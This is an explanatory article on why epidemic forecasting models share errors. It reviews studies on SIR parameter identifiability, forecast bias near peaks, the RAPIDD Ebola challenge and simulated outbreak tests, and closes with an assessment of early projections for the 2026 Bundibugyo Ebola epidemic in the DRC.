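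Some quantities become clear sooner than others. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, started with broad ranges of possible values for the SIR parameters and calculated how much daily data should raise the probability of the true value. They found three phases:

1. During exponential growth, the data quickly reveal the growth rate but leave many combinations of transmission, recovery and initial susceptibility.
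2. As growth slows, the height and timing of the peak become clearer.
3. During the decline, the data gradually reveal the recovery rate, and this rules out some of the remaining combinations.

By the peak, the data were expected to make the true values of the growth rate, peak height and peak date each more than 20 times as probable as they were before any data came in. The gain was much smaller for R0 and the final size. Increasing the number of observations before the peak from 10 to 40 added little information about R0, but the same increase spread over a longer period added a lot. Slower and smaller outbreaks were harder to learn about.

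These results are more encouraging about the peak than about R0. But the fitted model had the correct structure, and the epidemic in this experiment could end only by running out of susceptible people. A real peak can also come from a lockdown or from people avoiding one another, and neither can be predicted from the early growth rate.

*Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions for a wider set of models. The researchers fitted growth curves and compartmental models to simulated data, with 500 noisy datasets for each set-up. They measured uncertainty as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the top and bottom of a parameter's confidence interval, so a value of 1 means the top is ten times the bottom. Uncertainty generally fell as the data covered a longer period, but it stayed larger for processes that nobody observes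 directly, such as the time between catching an infection and becoming infectious. The researchers warn that a narrow interval can still miss the true value, much as a small spread between models can.

Two versions of a model can also fit the available counts about equally well and still differ on how many people are left to infect. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* (2022), Gallo, Frasca and colleagues studied a model in which some infectious people have no symptoms and go uncounted. In one set-up, they shifted the unknown parameters by 30% of their overall size in the direction hardest to detect from the data. The curves for symptomatic and recovered people barely moved, while those for asymptomatic and susceptible people changed substantially.

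Other kinds of data can reduce some of this uncertainty about parameters, which fitting a second model to the same case counts can't do. Gallo and colleagues prove that measuring another variable, or fixing a parameter from independent knowledge, never makes the remaining parameters harder to identify. In simulated epidemics, *Resolving parameter uncertainty in SIR models through population-level serological surveillance* found parameter errors above 1,000% when the model treated detected cases as all cases, even though the fits looked reasonable. One blood survey of how many people had already been infected reduced the uncertainty by orders of magnitude.

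### When a lockdown decides the peak

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether early data can show that a lockdown will end an epidemic's growth. They added a compartment for confined people to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p. As long as only a small part of the population has been infected, the lockdown makes cases fall only if

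R0 × p/(p + q) < 1

If the left-hand side stays above 1, growth slows for a while and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. The case curve bends in both situations, so no one can tell from the bend which situation they are in.

The researchers fitted this model to Spain's data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after the national lockdown began. It matched the past data closely, but its 95% interval ranged from an epidemic that levelled off to one that kept growing exponentially. Only 26% of the fitted parameter combinations led to a peak.

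Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The peak doesn't prove that the 26% was wrong, because the forecast assumed that the earlier, looser measures would continue. But a planner who took the model's central curve as a forecast would have expected continued growth, even though the whole interval showed that this was uncertain given the data.

Castro and colleagues also generated data from the model itself, with no noise or gaps, using parameters for which the lockdown fails. When they fitted only the growth phase, the range of forecasts still widened over time. The fit correctly indicated that the lockdown would probably fail, giving it a 3% chance of success, but left the number of cases very uncertain. Adding days of data did not always narrow the forecasts. Even after Spain's real peak, cases departed from the most likely path about two weeks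 into the forecast, and the date on which they would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by around three months.

Growth-curve models have a different weakness. Logistic and Gompertz curves always level off, so they can't represent a lockdown that slows an epidemic without stopping it. If several of these models are fitted to the same bending curve, they will all forecast a peak because their shape always implies one.

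Estimates of an outbreak's final size are also unstable near the turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted the Richards model, a more flexible S-shaped curve, to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. The second phase reached its turning point on 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the model estimated a final total of 223 cases, with an interval of 200 to 247. Four more days of data raised the estimate to 271, and by 6 June it had settled at 249, just outside the first interval. The method could detect turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* similarly found that the estimated final size converged once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

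### Errors that reach every model

Some forecast errors come from the data, and others from changes in the epidemic that the data don't yet show. Both kinds can affect models of every structure at once.

**Unknown and changing case detection.** A model that counts only reported cases as infections overestimates how many people are still susceptible. Suppose one infection in ten is reported in the population of 1,000,000 above. A model with the right β and γ that assumes complete reporting will forecast 583,000 reported cases when there will be 58,300, and will put the peak about 23 days too late. *Predicting Infection of COVID-19 in Japan* (2020) put the peak on 12 July if 5% of infections were identified, 23 July if 10% were and 30 July if 20% were. The forecast share of people infectious at the peak fell from 3.8% with 5% identified to 2.1% with 20% identified.

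Changes in testing distort the growth rate as well. If infections grow at 0.1 per day while the share of them that is reported doubles over two weeks, reported cases grow at about 0.15 per day. Cases then double every 4.6 days, while infections double every 6.9, and forecasts are too high. When laboratories reach their capacity, forecasts are too low.

Because of reporting delays, the latest counts are usually incomplete, which makes growth look slower than it is and lowers forecasts. With a growth rate of 0.1 per day, infections double in about a week. If only 80% of the latest week's cases have been reported, the doubling time appears to be about ten days. Modellers can correct for this, but their forecasts will be too high if they expect more late reports than arrive. After a peak, delays push forecasts up, because counts keep rising for a while after infections begin to fall.

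People often reduce their contacts as an epidemic worsens, and governments impose restrictions. Forecasts that continue the earlier trend are then too high. In the example with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, cutting contacts by a third stops growth. Four weeks later, a forecast that assumed steady growth would be 16 times too high. When people relax or governments lift restrictions, forecasts based on the earlier decline tend to be too low. A forecast can also contribute to its own error if it alarms people enough to change what they do.

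A more transmissible variant can make forecasts too low, because its growth barely shows in total counts while it is rare. Suppose 95% of infections come from a strain that is shrinking by 3% a day and 5% from one that is growing by 10% a day. Total infections are falling, and a forecast that extends the current trend puts them at about half their present level in four weeks. But if both strains continue at these rates, total infections will rise by about a quarter, to more than twice the forecast.

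People with many contacts tend to catch an infection early. Once they have recovered, the epidemic slows sooner than predicted by a model that assumes everyone has the same number of contacts, so that model's forecasts of the peak and final size are too high. Suppose half the population has three times as many contacts as the other half, and people are three times as likely to meet someone from the high-contact half. An epidemic with an R0 of 1.5 then infects 44% of people instead of 58%, even though its initial growth rate is the same. The model's forecasts are too low when an infection that has slowed in one community reaches another where most people are still susceptible.

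While case numbers are small, an outbreak can by chance grow faster than it usually would because a few people infect many others, or more slowly because a few infect nobody. The direction can't be known in advance, but every team fits its model to the same early data, so their forecasts can all be wrong in the same direction. Early growth may also be biased upward in the outbreaks that get modelled, because modellers are less likely to study outbreaks that die out by chance.

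In *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, Mattamira and Feldman (2025) ran 1,000 random simulations for each of 16 combinations of transmission and recovery rates. The simulations departed most from the average curve before the peak and when R0 was low, and these departures persisted from one day to the next. Modellers often treat them as separate daily errors that cancel out. Mattamira and Feldman found that this makes parameters look easier to estimate than they are. Teams working independently can all make this simplification and produce intervals that are too narrow.

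*Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* shows that chance leaves the final size of a small, controlled outbreak highly uncertain even when the parameters are known perfectly. In the paper's simplest case, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds the mean when each case infects more than about 0.41 others on average.

Some of these causes raise forecasts and others lower them, so they can partly offset one another. But as a wave approaches its peak, low case detection, uneven contacts and people's responses all tend to make forecasts too high. When a new variant begins to spread, the models are more likely to share the opposite error and forecast too low. A fixed downward adjustment to correct the first error would make the second worse.

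A model that represents transmission can still miss a peak if its forecasts assume that transmission will stay the same. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* compared a mechanistic model, which held the transmission rate at its latest estimate, with an autoregressive model, which extrapolates from recent counts. In 14-day forecasts, both predicted the same turning point in early August poorly, but the autoregressive model did better around the peak on every measure.

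### One repair for several models

If models overshoot peaks for a common reason, the same correction should improve all of them. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, tested a correction that they call epimodulation. It adds to any forecast the slowing of growth that comes as an epidemic uses up susceptible people:

adjusted forecast = original forecast × e^(−θ × cumulative forecast)

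The parameter θ controls how strongly growth slows. The researchers estimated it as the value that would have most improved the model's earlier forecasts. In an invented example, a θ of 0.0005 reduces weekly forecasts of 100, 200, 400 and 800 admissions to 95, 172, 282 and 378, so the largest and most distant forecasts fall the most.

They applied the correction to three statistical methods that have no built-in peak: ARIMA, Holt-Winters (which smooths the recent level and trend) and a spline (a flexible curve). They made retrospective forecasts of US hospital admissions, covering October 2020 to September 2023 for COVID-19 and January 2022 to May 2023 for influenza. Averaged across the three methods, the mean absolute error fell by these amounts:

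| | COVID-19 | Influenza |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 10.2% | 19.5% |
| Largest wave | 20.7% | 25.5% |
| One week ahead | 2.5% | 11.1% |
| Four weeks ahead | 12.9% | 22.9% |

The correction also improved the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks. The version of the study later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* tested a wide range of models and found improvements of up to 55% during peaks, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *A New Tool for Healthcare Gives Better Outbreak Forecasts*.

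The correction multiplies each forecast by a number no greater than 1, so it can only lower forecasts. It could reduce the error only if the original forecasts had been too high often enough to outweigh the cases where lowering them made them less accurate. Three different methods therefore shared an upward bias around peaks. The hub's ensemble had some of the same bias, even though it averaged many teams' models, including mechanistic ones.

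This was only part of the problem, since the ensemble's error before and during peaks fell by just 10%. The improvement also does not prove that the original models failed because they ignored immunity. Changes in behaviour slow epidemics too, and Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that overprediction has several possible causes that are hard to separate.

The correction also needs an earlier slowdown to estimate θ from, which a new epidemic doesn't provide. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, the estimate of θ stayed at zero until growth in the first wave began to slow, so the corrected and uncorrected forecasts were identical until then. The COVID-19 gains also shrank over the three years, and the spline's one-week forecasts became 2% worse. For the largest COVID-19 wave, the measured period (January to March 2022) included much of the decline, when lowering a forecast that is still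 rising is especially likely to help.

### Forecasts for the next few weeks

Forecasts made before the peak can still be useful, since hospitals often need to know about the next two weeks more than the final total. In the worked example, the larger epidemic grows from 1,000 infections to about 4,030 in two weeks, and the smaller one to about 3,820, so a forecaster who had the population wrong by a factor of ten would be off by only about 5%. After four weeks the totals are about 16,000 and 12,600, a difference of 27%, and by the end they differ by a factor of ten.

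The delay between infection and hospital admission or death can also help forecasts of those outcomes. Many of the people who will need a bed next week have already caught the infection, so a change in behaviour today won't affect them. The delay helps less with longer-range forecasts, and hardly at all with forecasts of new infections. In the worked example, if contacts fall by a third on the day of the forecast, a two-week forecast of new infections will be four times too high.

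Modellers have produced useful short-range forecasts in real outbreaks. *Real-time analysis of the diphtheria outbreak in forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals* reports that by 20 December its forecasts for the outbreak in Bangladesh were reliable two weeks ahead, when decision-makers knew little about how large the epidemic might become. Castro and colleagues also accept that predictions are reliable over a short period.

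For familiar diseases, it may be possible to tell that a peak is close. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* describes a system that monitored influenza-like illness and hospital admissions for influenza and respiratory syncytial virus across all 50 US states. In the 2024–2025 season, it detected 97% of peaks, about two weeks ahead on average, and more than 82% of its alerts were correct. This is good evidence that forecasters can anticipate some turning points. But these diseases return regularly, so the system could use data from earlier outbreaks, and forecasters can know that a peak is near without knowing how high it will be.

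Agreement among models on a two-week forecast deserves more confidence than the same models' agreement on the height of the peak. A two-week forecast depends mainly on the growth rate, which modelers can estimate from the data if testing and reporting are stable. The height of the peak also depends on how many people remain susceptible and how everyone will behave, which the models may all have assumed.

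## Experiments with simulated outbreaks, where the truth is known

A real epidemic happens only once, and nobody finds out exactly how many people it infected, so when a forecast fails, it is hard to say how much of the error came from the model, the data or chance. Simulated outbreaks make these sources of error easier to separate. Organisers run a detailed epidemic model, add reporting errors to its output and release the resulting counts to forecasting teams in stages. They can score the forecasts against the true course of the simulated epidemic and vary the conditions, for instance by giving teams good data on one outbreak and poor data on another, or by asking for forecasts both before and after the peak.

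Dudlev, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026), in *Reservoir*, describe a public collection of 500,000 simulated outbreaks, each with the true number of infections and the noisy counts that a health agency would have seen. An older and much smaller experiment is more informative about agreement among models, because separate teams took part using their own models.

### The RAPIDD Ebola challenge

In late 2015, as the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was ending, a US government research programme called RAPIDD ran a forecasting challenge with four invented Ebola outbreaks. The many forecasts made during the real epidemic were hard to compare because modellers had made them at different times and from different data. *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. Sixteen academic groups and government agencies formed eight teams. Their models ranged from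 a two-parameter logistic curve to an agent-based simulation, with renewal-equation and compartmental models in between.

The outbreaks came from an agent-based model of Liberia that simulated households, hospitals, Ebola treatment units, safe burials and changes in people's behaviour. In a companion paper, Ajelli, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain that the organisers made the data imitate the way officials had collected, reported and communicated information in the real epidemic. The four scenarios became progressively harder:

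| Scenario | Course of the outbreak | Data given to the teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled | Individual patient records, little noise |
| 2 | Controlled | Intermediate quality and quantity |
| 3 | Controlled | Sparse, more noise |
| 4 | Not controlled | Sparse, more noise, little information on control measures |

The organisers released data on each outbreak at five points, typically two while cases were rising, one near the peak and two during the decline. Each time, the teams forecast new cases for the next four weeks, the size and date of the peak, and the outbreak's final size. They also estimated quantities such as the reproduction number and the fatality rate. For each of these 140 targets, the organisers asked for a best estimate and an interval with a 50% chance of containing the true value.

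Teams couldn't see one another's forecasts, which reduced the risk of copying. But the organisers circulated graphs of the average and range of the forecasts after each round, so the teams weren't completely isolated.

### Weekly case forecasts

The table gives the average percentage error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The weighted ensemble gave more weight to models that had been more accurate at earlier releases, and the baseline extrapolated from the latest three weekly counts.

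| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median single model | 24% | 48% | 63% | 24% | 40% |
| Best single model | 10% | 27% | 36% | 15% | 30% |
| Simple mean of the models | 13% | 39% | 51% | 16% | 30% |
| Weighted ensemble | 9% | 40% | 46% | 13% | 27% |
| Baseline | 31% | 37% | 124% | 35% | 57% |

Over all four scenarios combined, the weighted ensemble was more accurate than any individual model. Its margin over the best one was small, though, and in scenarios 2 and 3 at least one model did better than the ensemble. Viboud and colleagues also introduced the weighting only after the challenge had ended. The simple mean, which the organisers calculated during the challenge, just matched the best model overall. Still, nobody knew in advance which model would be best, and a planner who picked a typical one would have had an error of 40%.

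The reduction in error from averaging gives a rough idea of how correlated the models' errors were. If eight equally accurate models are typically off by 40% and their average is typically off by 30%, the formula given earlier implies an error correlation of about 0.5. Percentage errors don't strictly fit that formula, but the result is not far from the 0.6 that Dudley and Eisenberg found in the US COVID-19 hub.

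More complex models were not more accurate. One of the two best models, from Imperial College London, had two parameters, and so did the worst, the logistic curve. Both of the best models let the reproduction number change over time and estimated it from only a recent part of the outbreak, whereas the logistic curve had to fit all the data from the first week onwards. In a later analysis, adding a parameter that allowed early growth to be slower than exponential significantly improved the logistic curve's forecasts. A model's structure and the way its team fitted it both seem to have mattered, but eight teams are too few to separate their effects.

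A team at McMaster University ran two models, a compartmental model with 27 parameters and one based on the renewal equation. Comparing them at least removes differences in skill between teams. Champredon's *Two approaches to forecast Ebola synthetic epidemics* reports that neither was consistently better. Complex models did have other uses. For example, only the agent-based model consistently produced forecasts for individual counties.

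Most teams were overconfident. On average, their 50% intervals contained the true weekly count only 38.6% of the time. *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* (Chowell and Luo, 2021) later used the same four outbreaks to test a way to make intervals more realistic. It combined three growth curves into two kinds of ensemble. One simulates counts that vary by chance around the weighted average of the curves. The other picks a curve at random at each time point and simulates a count around that curve's value, so disagreement between the curves widens the interval.

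If two equally weighted curves give 100 and 200 cases, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 12 around their average of 150. Picking one of the two curves at random instead raises the standard deviation to about 51. In scenario 1, the 95% intervals for four-week forecasts contained about 76% of outcomes when the curves were averaged and 89% when one was picked at random.

### Final size and the fourth scenario

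At the first data release, the teams' estimates of the reproduction number ranged from 1.0 to 2.7, although the organisers had set it between 1.5 and 1.6 in every scenario. Forecasts of the epidemic's final size had errors of 260% to 800%. Viboud and colleagues report that by the second release, just before the peak, the estimates of final size were within 20% of the true value.

This result is better than one would expect, given how weakly early case counts predict final size. The organisers had given the teams some help by telling them that every outbreak would include control measures, though not which ones or when. A modeller who expected transmission to fall would have been right in the first three scenarios.

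In scenario 4, the control measures were too weak and the epidemic kept growing. Every model underestimated its final size. Most models also forecast a peak within the simulated period, although none occurred. The median error in the timing of the peak was eight weeks, compared with zero in the other scenarios.

Viboud and colleagues attribute much of this failure to the data. Around the fourth release, noise and reporting errors produced a dip in reported cases, which most models fitted as a real fall in transmission. Cases then began to rise again. The agent-based model that had generated the outbreak also failed to predict this rise when researchers who didn't know what noise the organisers had added fitted it to the same data. Its structure was correct, but it relied on the same faulty data as every other model.

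The dip is probably only part of the explanation. The eight-week median covers forecasts from all five releases, so some of the large errors almost certainly came before the dip. Teams may also have expected the control measures to work, as they had in the other outbreaks.

Someone who judged the models by their weekly forecasts would have had little reason to suspect this shared error in their predictions for the following months. In scenario 4, the median model's weekly forecasts were off by 24%, the same as in the scenario with the best data, and the simple mean was off by only 16%.

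In the controlled outbreaks, the models tended to overestimate final size instead. Across all four scenarios, 33% of the intervals for final size lay entirely above the true value and 18% entirely below it. Since the forecasts for scenario 4 were too low, the overestimates must have come from the other three.

Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2018), at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, describe one cause of forecast error in *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model*. They assumed that transmission would stay at its latest estimated level. In scenario 1 it was generally falling, so their forecasts for individual counties became increasingly too high at longer range, and some went wrong just before a local peak.

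Their latest estimate was also out of date. In the model, symptoms appeared around six days after infection and cases were reported about a week after that, so the case counts contained almost no information about transmission in the previous two weeks. Other models that rely on reported cases have a similar lag.

### Which models won on simulated hospital data

*Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* covers many more outbreaks than RAPIDD, but one research group ran all the models. The researchers used Covasim, an agent-based model of COVID-19, to simulate 324 outbreaks in a population of one million with Sweden's age structure. They halved, kept or doubled each of four parameters:

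- the time from first symptoms to severe illness
- the time people without symptoms take to recover
- the share of infected people who develop symptoms
- the share of people with symptoms who become severely ill

This gives 81 combinations, and the researchers ran each with four patterns of movement: constant, seasonal, interrupted by lockdowns, and copied from real data for a Swedish region.

Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead. Seven were compartmental models, two were exponential curves and five used recent values in other ways. The simplest of these, the baseline, repeated the average of the past week. The researchers excluded points with fewer than ten people in hospital, which made up 44% of the data, because a model could otherwise have ranked first by doing well when few people were in hospital.

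No model was best throughout. A vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts hospital numbers, infections and movement together from their recent values, had the best average rank on the WIS at both 7 and 14 days. But an exponential curve had the lowest average percentage error, with 17% at 7 days and 39% at 14 days, against 31% and 110% for VAR. VAR was usually among the better models but sometimes missed badly. The exponential curve gave good central estimates, but its intervals were sometimes far too wide, so it ranked poorly on the WIS.

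The results also depended on how fast the infection was spreading. In the 14-day forecasts, VAR did very well when the reproduction number was above 1.2, but six models outranked it when the number was between 0.5 and 0.8. When the number was below 0.5, the best model was SEIR-Mob, a compartmental model that uses movement data to estimate transmission. Seven models outranked SEIR-Mob when the reproduction number was between 1.2 and 3. Every compartmental model ranked better at 14 days than at 7, while VAR and the other autoregressive models, apart from the baseline, ranked worse.

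Models with different strengths are well suited to an ensemble. Three of the study's six ensembles outranked all 14 models on the WIS. One took the median of the forecasts, one used weights chosen to minimise past WIS, and one changed its weights according to the current reproduction number. The last did best overall, with the median close behind. But when forecasts were scored only on the error of the central estimate, no ensemble beat the best single models across all the outbreaks.

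The researchers also compared the spread of the models' 7-day forecasts with the error of the median ensemble and found a correlation of 0.51. In these simulations, the ensemble's error tended to be smaller when the models agreed closely.

### What simulated tests leave out

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 language models written reports on the first 20 days of four simulated epidemics, each among 5,000 people, and asked how many new infections there would be by day 40 and day 60. The researchers reran each epidemic 1,000 times from day 20 so they could score the forecasts against the range of possible outcomes. Without vaccination, 19 of the 24 models beat a climatological forecast, which assumed that each epidemic would grow as the others had. Only 7 beat an SIR forecast calculated from the information in the report. This part of the test had only eight questions,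 and the researchers used the lowest reasoning setting where they could control it, so the results are weak evidence of the best that language models can do.

The SIR forecast had an advantage because its equations closely resembled the rules of the simulated epidemics and the report supplied the disease parameters. A simulator is itself a model, and a forecasting model with a similar structure will often do well for that reason alone. Chowell and Luo show this with data they generated from a Gompertz curve. As they expected, the Gompertz model had smaller errors than the two other growth curves and both ensembles. On data from a compartmental model, the Richards curve had the smallest errors.

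In RAPIDD, researchers also fitted the agent-based model to the noisy data it had generated. Its weekly forecasts had an average error of 24%, against 27% for the weighted ensemble and 40% for the median single model. Viboud and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't exact, because this model had information about geography that the teams lacked but didn't use the situation reports that the teams received. Still, the 24% error suggests that noise and fitting choices limit accuracy a good deal even when the model's structure is correct.

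Knowing part of the simulator doesn't always help, though. In the hospital study, one compartmental model that used Covasim's true average recovery times did only slightly better on the WIS than a version that estimated them, and its central estimate had a larger error.

Models that do well in a simulation may do worse on real data. The hospital study's main tests had no reporting delays or errors, and everyone was susceptible at the start. The researchers then ran the same models on COVID-19 data from five countries in 2020. At 14 days, 8 of the other 13 models had a lower percentage error than the baseline in the simulations, but only one did on the real data. This may be partly because the real epidemics moved more slowly, which made the baseline harder to beat.

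The median ensemble had an error of 27% at 14 days, compared with 38% for the baseline. The adaptive ensemble, whose weights were fitted to the simulations, had an error of 56%, although it still ranked well on the WIS. The median ensemble had no weights to fit, so it didn't depend on how closely the simulations resembled the real epidemics.

Designers can also leave out whole types of outbreak. By default, Dudlev and colleagues discard simulations that die out immediately, so a forecaster who practises on their collection will see too few outbreaks that fail to spread. A simulator that doesn't include new variants can't be used to test how forecasters would cope with them. Organisers can plan surprises, such as control measures that fail, but they can only include the ones they think of.

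The simulation designers' choices also determine how often the models fail together. Only one of RAPIDD's four outbreaks was uncontrolled, and each outbreak was a single run of the simulator. The challenge shows that models with very different structures can all miss in the same direction, but it can't establish how often that happens in real epidemics.

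## Early projections of the 2026 Ebola epidemic against what happened

On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. The virus had caused only two known outbreaks before, with 131 cases in Uganda in 2007 and 62 in the DRC in 2012, according to *Notes from the Field*. Within weeks, several teams had estimated how many people were already infected or projected how far the epidemic would spread.

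The World Health Organization (WHO) has published regular counts since then. The latest, in *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), is 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in the DRC by 2 December. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections of Bundibugyo Virus* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026) compiled the totals for the early months from official situation reports. The figure for 14 August comes from TravelHealthPro's *Outbreak Updates* (2026), and the other rows in this table come from WHO bulletins.

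| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Average new cases per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 1,406 | |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 48 |
| 14 August | 4,665 | 84 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 94 |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 80 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 68 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 62 |

Reported cases rose fastest in August, and the rise has slowed only gradually since. WHO (2026) attributes most of the August increase to continued transmission, and part of it to wider testing and officials clearing a data backlog. In early December the virus was still spreading in 44 of the 69 health zones it had reached.

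### How many people were already infected

Official counts miss infected people who never get tested, so some groups began by estimating the true number of infections. The European Union's public health agency, ECDC, compares three such estimates in *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026). For 16 May, Imperial College London estimated 1.2 to 2.4 times as many infections as reported cases. Epistorm, a group led by Northeastern University, estimated a ratio of 1.16 around the same date, with a 90% interval of 0.4 to 2.7. For 13 June, Epiforecasts, a consortium that includes modellers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, estimated a ratio of 3.0 to 10.2.

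The groups' ratios of infections to cases aren't comparable because they use different case counts, although the first two groups seem to agree with each other and disagree with the third. The choice of denominator matters more here than the choice of model. Epiforecasts divided its estimate of 2,321 to 8,011 infections by the 782 laboratory-confirmed cases. Epistorm's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) gives a median of 773 infections on 18 May, when the DRC had reported 516 suspected cases and 33 confirmed ones. That median is 1.5 times the suspected cases but 23 times the confirmed ones. ECDC's ratio of 1.16 implies another count, of about 670.

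In absolute numbers, the two May estimates were close. Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026) lists 336 suspected cases on 16 May. If that was the reported count, Imperial's ratio implies about 400 to 800 infections, and Epistorm's median falls within that range.

*Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the Imperial estimate, uses two methods to estimate the number of cases on 27 May. The first works backwards from the 240 suspected or confirmed deaths that the DRC had reported. If Ebola caused 30% of them, or 72, and the disease kills 33% of patients, there would have been 218 cases. But patients who die do so about 11 days after falling ill on average, and with a doubling time of 10 days, the number of cases would have slightly more than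 doubled in the meantime, which brings the estimate to 451.

The second method starts from three infected people who had travelled to Uganda. It uses the number of travellers who cross the border each day to estimate how large an outbreak would typically produce three such cases. The estimate was 945 cases if all three came from Ituri, the province at the centre of the epidemic.

McCabe and colleagues took the "broad convergence" of two independent methods as support for their conclusion that many cases were going undetected. The methods rely on different main data, so an error in the number of deaths wouldn't affect the estimate from travellers. But that estimate, 945 cases, is based on only three travellers, so its 95% interval runs from 196 to 2,274. The estimates from deaths range from 306 to 2,521 depending on the assumptions. Ranges this wide would probably have overlapped even if one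 method had been badly wrong, so the overlap is weak evidence that either was right.

Both methods also assume doubling times of 7 to 14 days and take the course of the illness from earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks. Shortening the doubling time from 14 days to 7 raises the first estimate from 371 to 596 and the second from 847 to 1,100, so a wrong doubling time would push both in the same direction. The official total on 27 May was 1,031 suspected or confirmed cases, more than either main estimate. Whether the results suggest undetected cases depends on how many of the suspected cases were really Ebola.

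Imperial's and Epistorm's estimates from travellers both assume that infected people were as likely to cross the border as anyone else. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that at least two of the three travellers had reportedly gone to Uganda for medical care. If sick people travel more than healthy ones, a smaller outbreak could produce three exported cases, and both groups' estimates are too high. Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026), in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*, used the cases imported into Uganda to estimate only an upper bound on the outbreak's size. Missing infected travellers would make the estimates too low. Epistorm's median rises from 773 to 1,350 if Uganda and other countries detected only half of the exported cases.

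Epiforecasts also used the exported cases, along with cases and deaths in the DRC, so all three groups relied at least partly on the same few travellers. Nobody knows how many people had the virus in May, so it isn't possible to say which estimate was closest.

### Projections that assumed a level of isolation

On 5 June, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections up to 22 August. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) used a branching process that began each simulation with one person who had caught the virus from an animal. They ran simulations until they had 500 in which the first death came by 24 April and total deaths reached an assumed number by 24 May, and discarded the rest.

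By 24 May, the DRC had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths. Because the true number was uncertain, the researchers ran their model assuming 50, 100 and 200 deaths. They also assumed that from 24 May a fixed share of people with symptoms (20%, 50%, 70% or 95%) would go into isolation, after two days on average, and infect nobody afterwards.

When simulations started from 50 deaths and 20% of patients were isolated, 65% reached at least 20,000 cases by 22 August. This share fell to 17% when half of patients were isolated and to 1% when 70% were. With 95% isolated, every simulation stayed below 10,000 cases. Starting from more deaths had much the same effect as responding later. With 70% isolated, 6% of simulations that started from 50 deaths reached 10,000 cases, compared with 42% of those that started from 200.

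By 22 August, the DRC had recorded 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infectious disease specialists. That already made it the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record by confirmed cases. CDC had projected a 65% chance of more than 20,000 cases, and the lower count doesn't show that this was a large overestimate.

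The 65% applies only if 20% of patients were isolated. To turn the projections into a forecast, CDC would have had to say how likely each level of isolation was:

P(at least 20,000 cases) = sum over the four levels of P(at least 20,000 cases | level) × P(level)

Treating the four levels as equally likely gives a probability of 21%, while giving the 20% level a 70% chance and the others 10% each gives 47%. The projections that start from 50 deaths are consistent with any probability from 0 to 65%, depending on the chance assigned to each level, so they don't provide a single forecast to score.

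A fairer test would rerun the model with the share of patients who were actually isolated and compare the result with the outcome. That share is hard to establish, and it probably changed over time, whereas each scenario held it constant. Some evidence suggests that many patients were never isolated. WHO (2026) reports that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before mid-November occurred outside treatment centres. But these figures cover a later period, and people who died outside treatment centres may not be typical of all patients.

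The comparison also mixes two kinds of count. The model's cases include everyone who falls ill, while the official figure includes only people with a positive test. The 5,514 confirmed cases would mean fewer than 10,000 in total if tests had confirmed more than 55% of cases, and more than 20,000 if they had confirmed fewer than 28%. Applying the June ratio from Epiforecasts to the August count gives 16,500 to 56,000 infections, though there is no particular reason to think the ratio stayed the same. The confirmed count is therefore not enough to tell which of CDC's size ranges the epidemic ended up in, or whether the model was right about it.

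ECDC's main objection is to one of the model's inputs, the reproduction number. The median R0 in the simulations was 2.51, while an estimate for the 2012 outbreak of the same virus in the DRC was 1.37, with an interval of 0.85 to 2.02. If isolated patients infected nobody, stopping growth would require isolating 60% of patients with an R0 of 2.51 but only 27% with an R0 of 1.37, so the 50% scenario would describe a shrinking outbreak at the lower value. ECDC concludes that CDC may have overestimated the number of infections, and adds that the model left out people's efforts to avoid contact with the sick.

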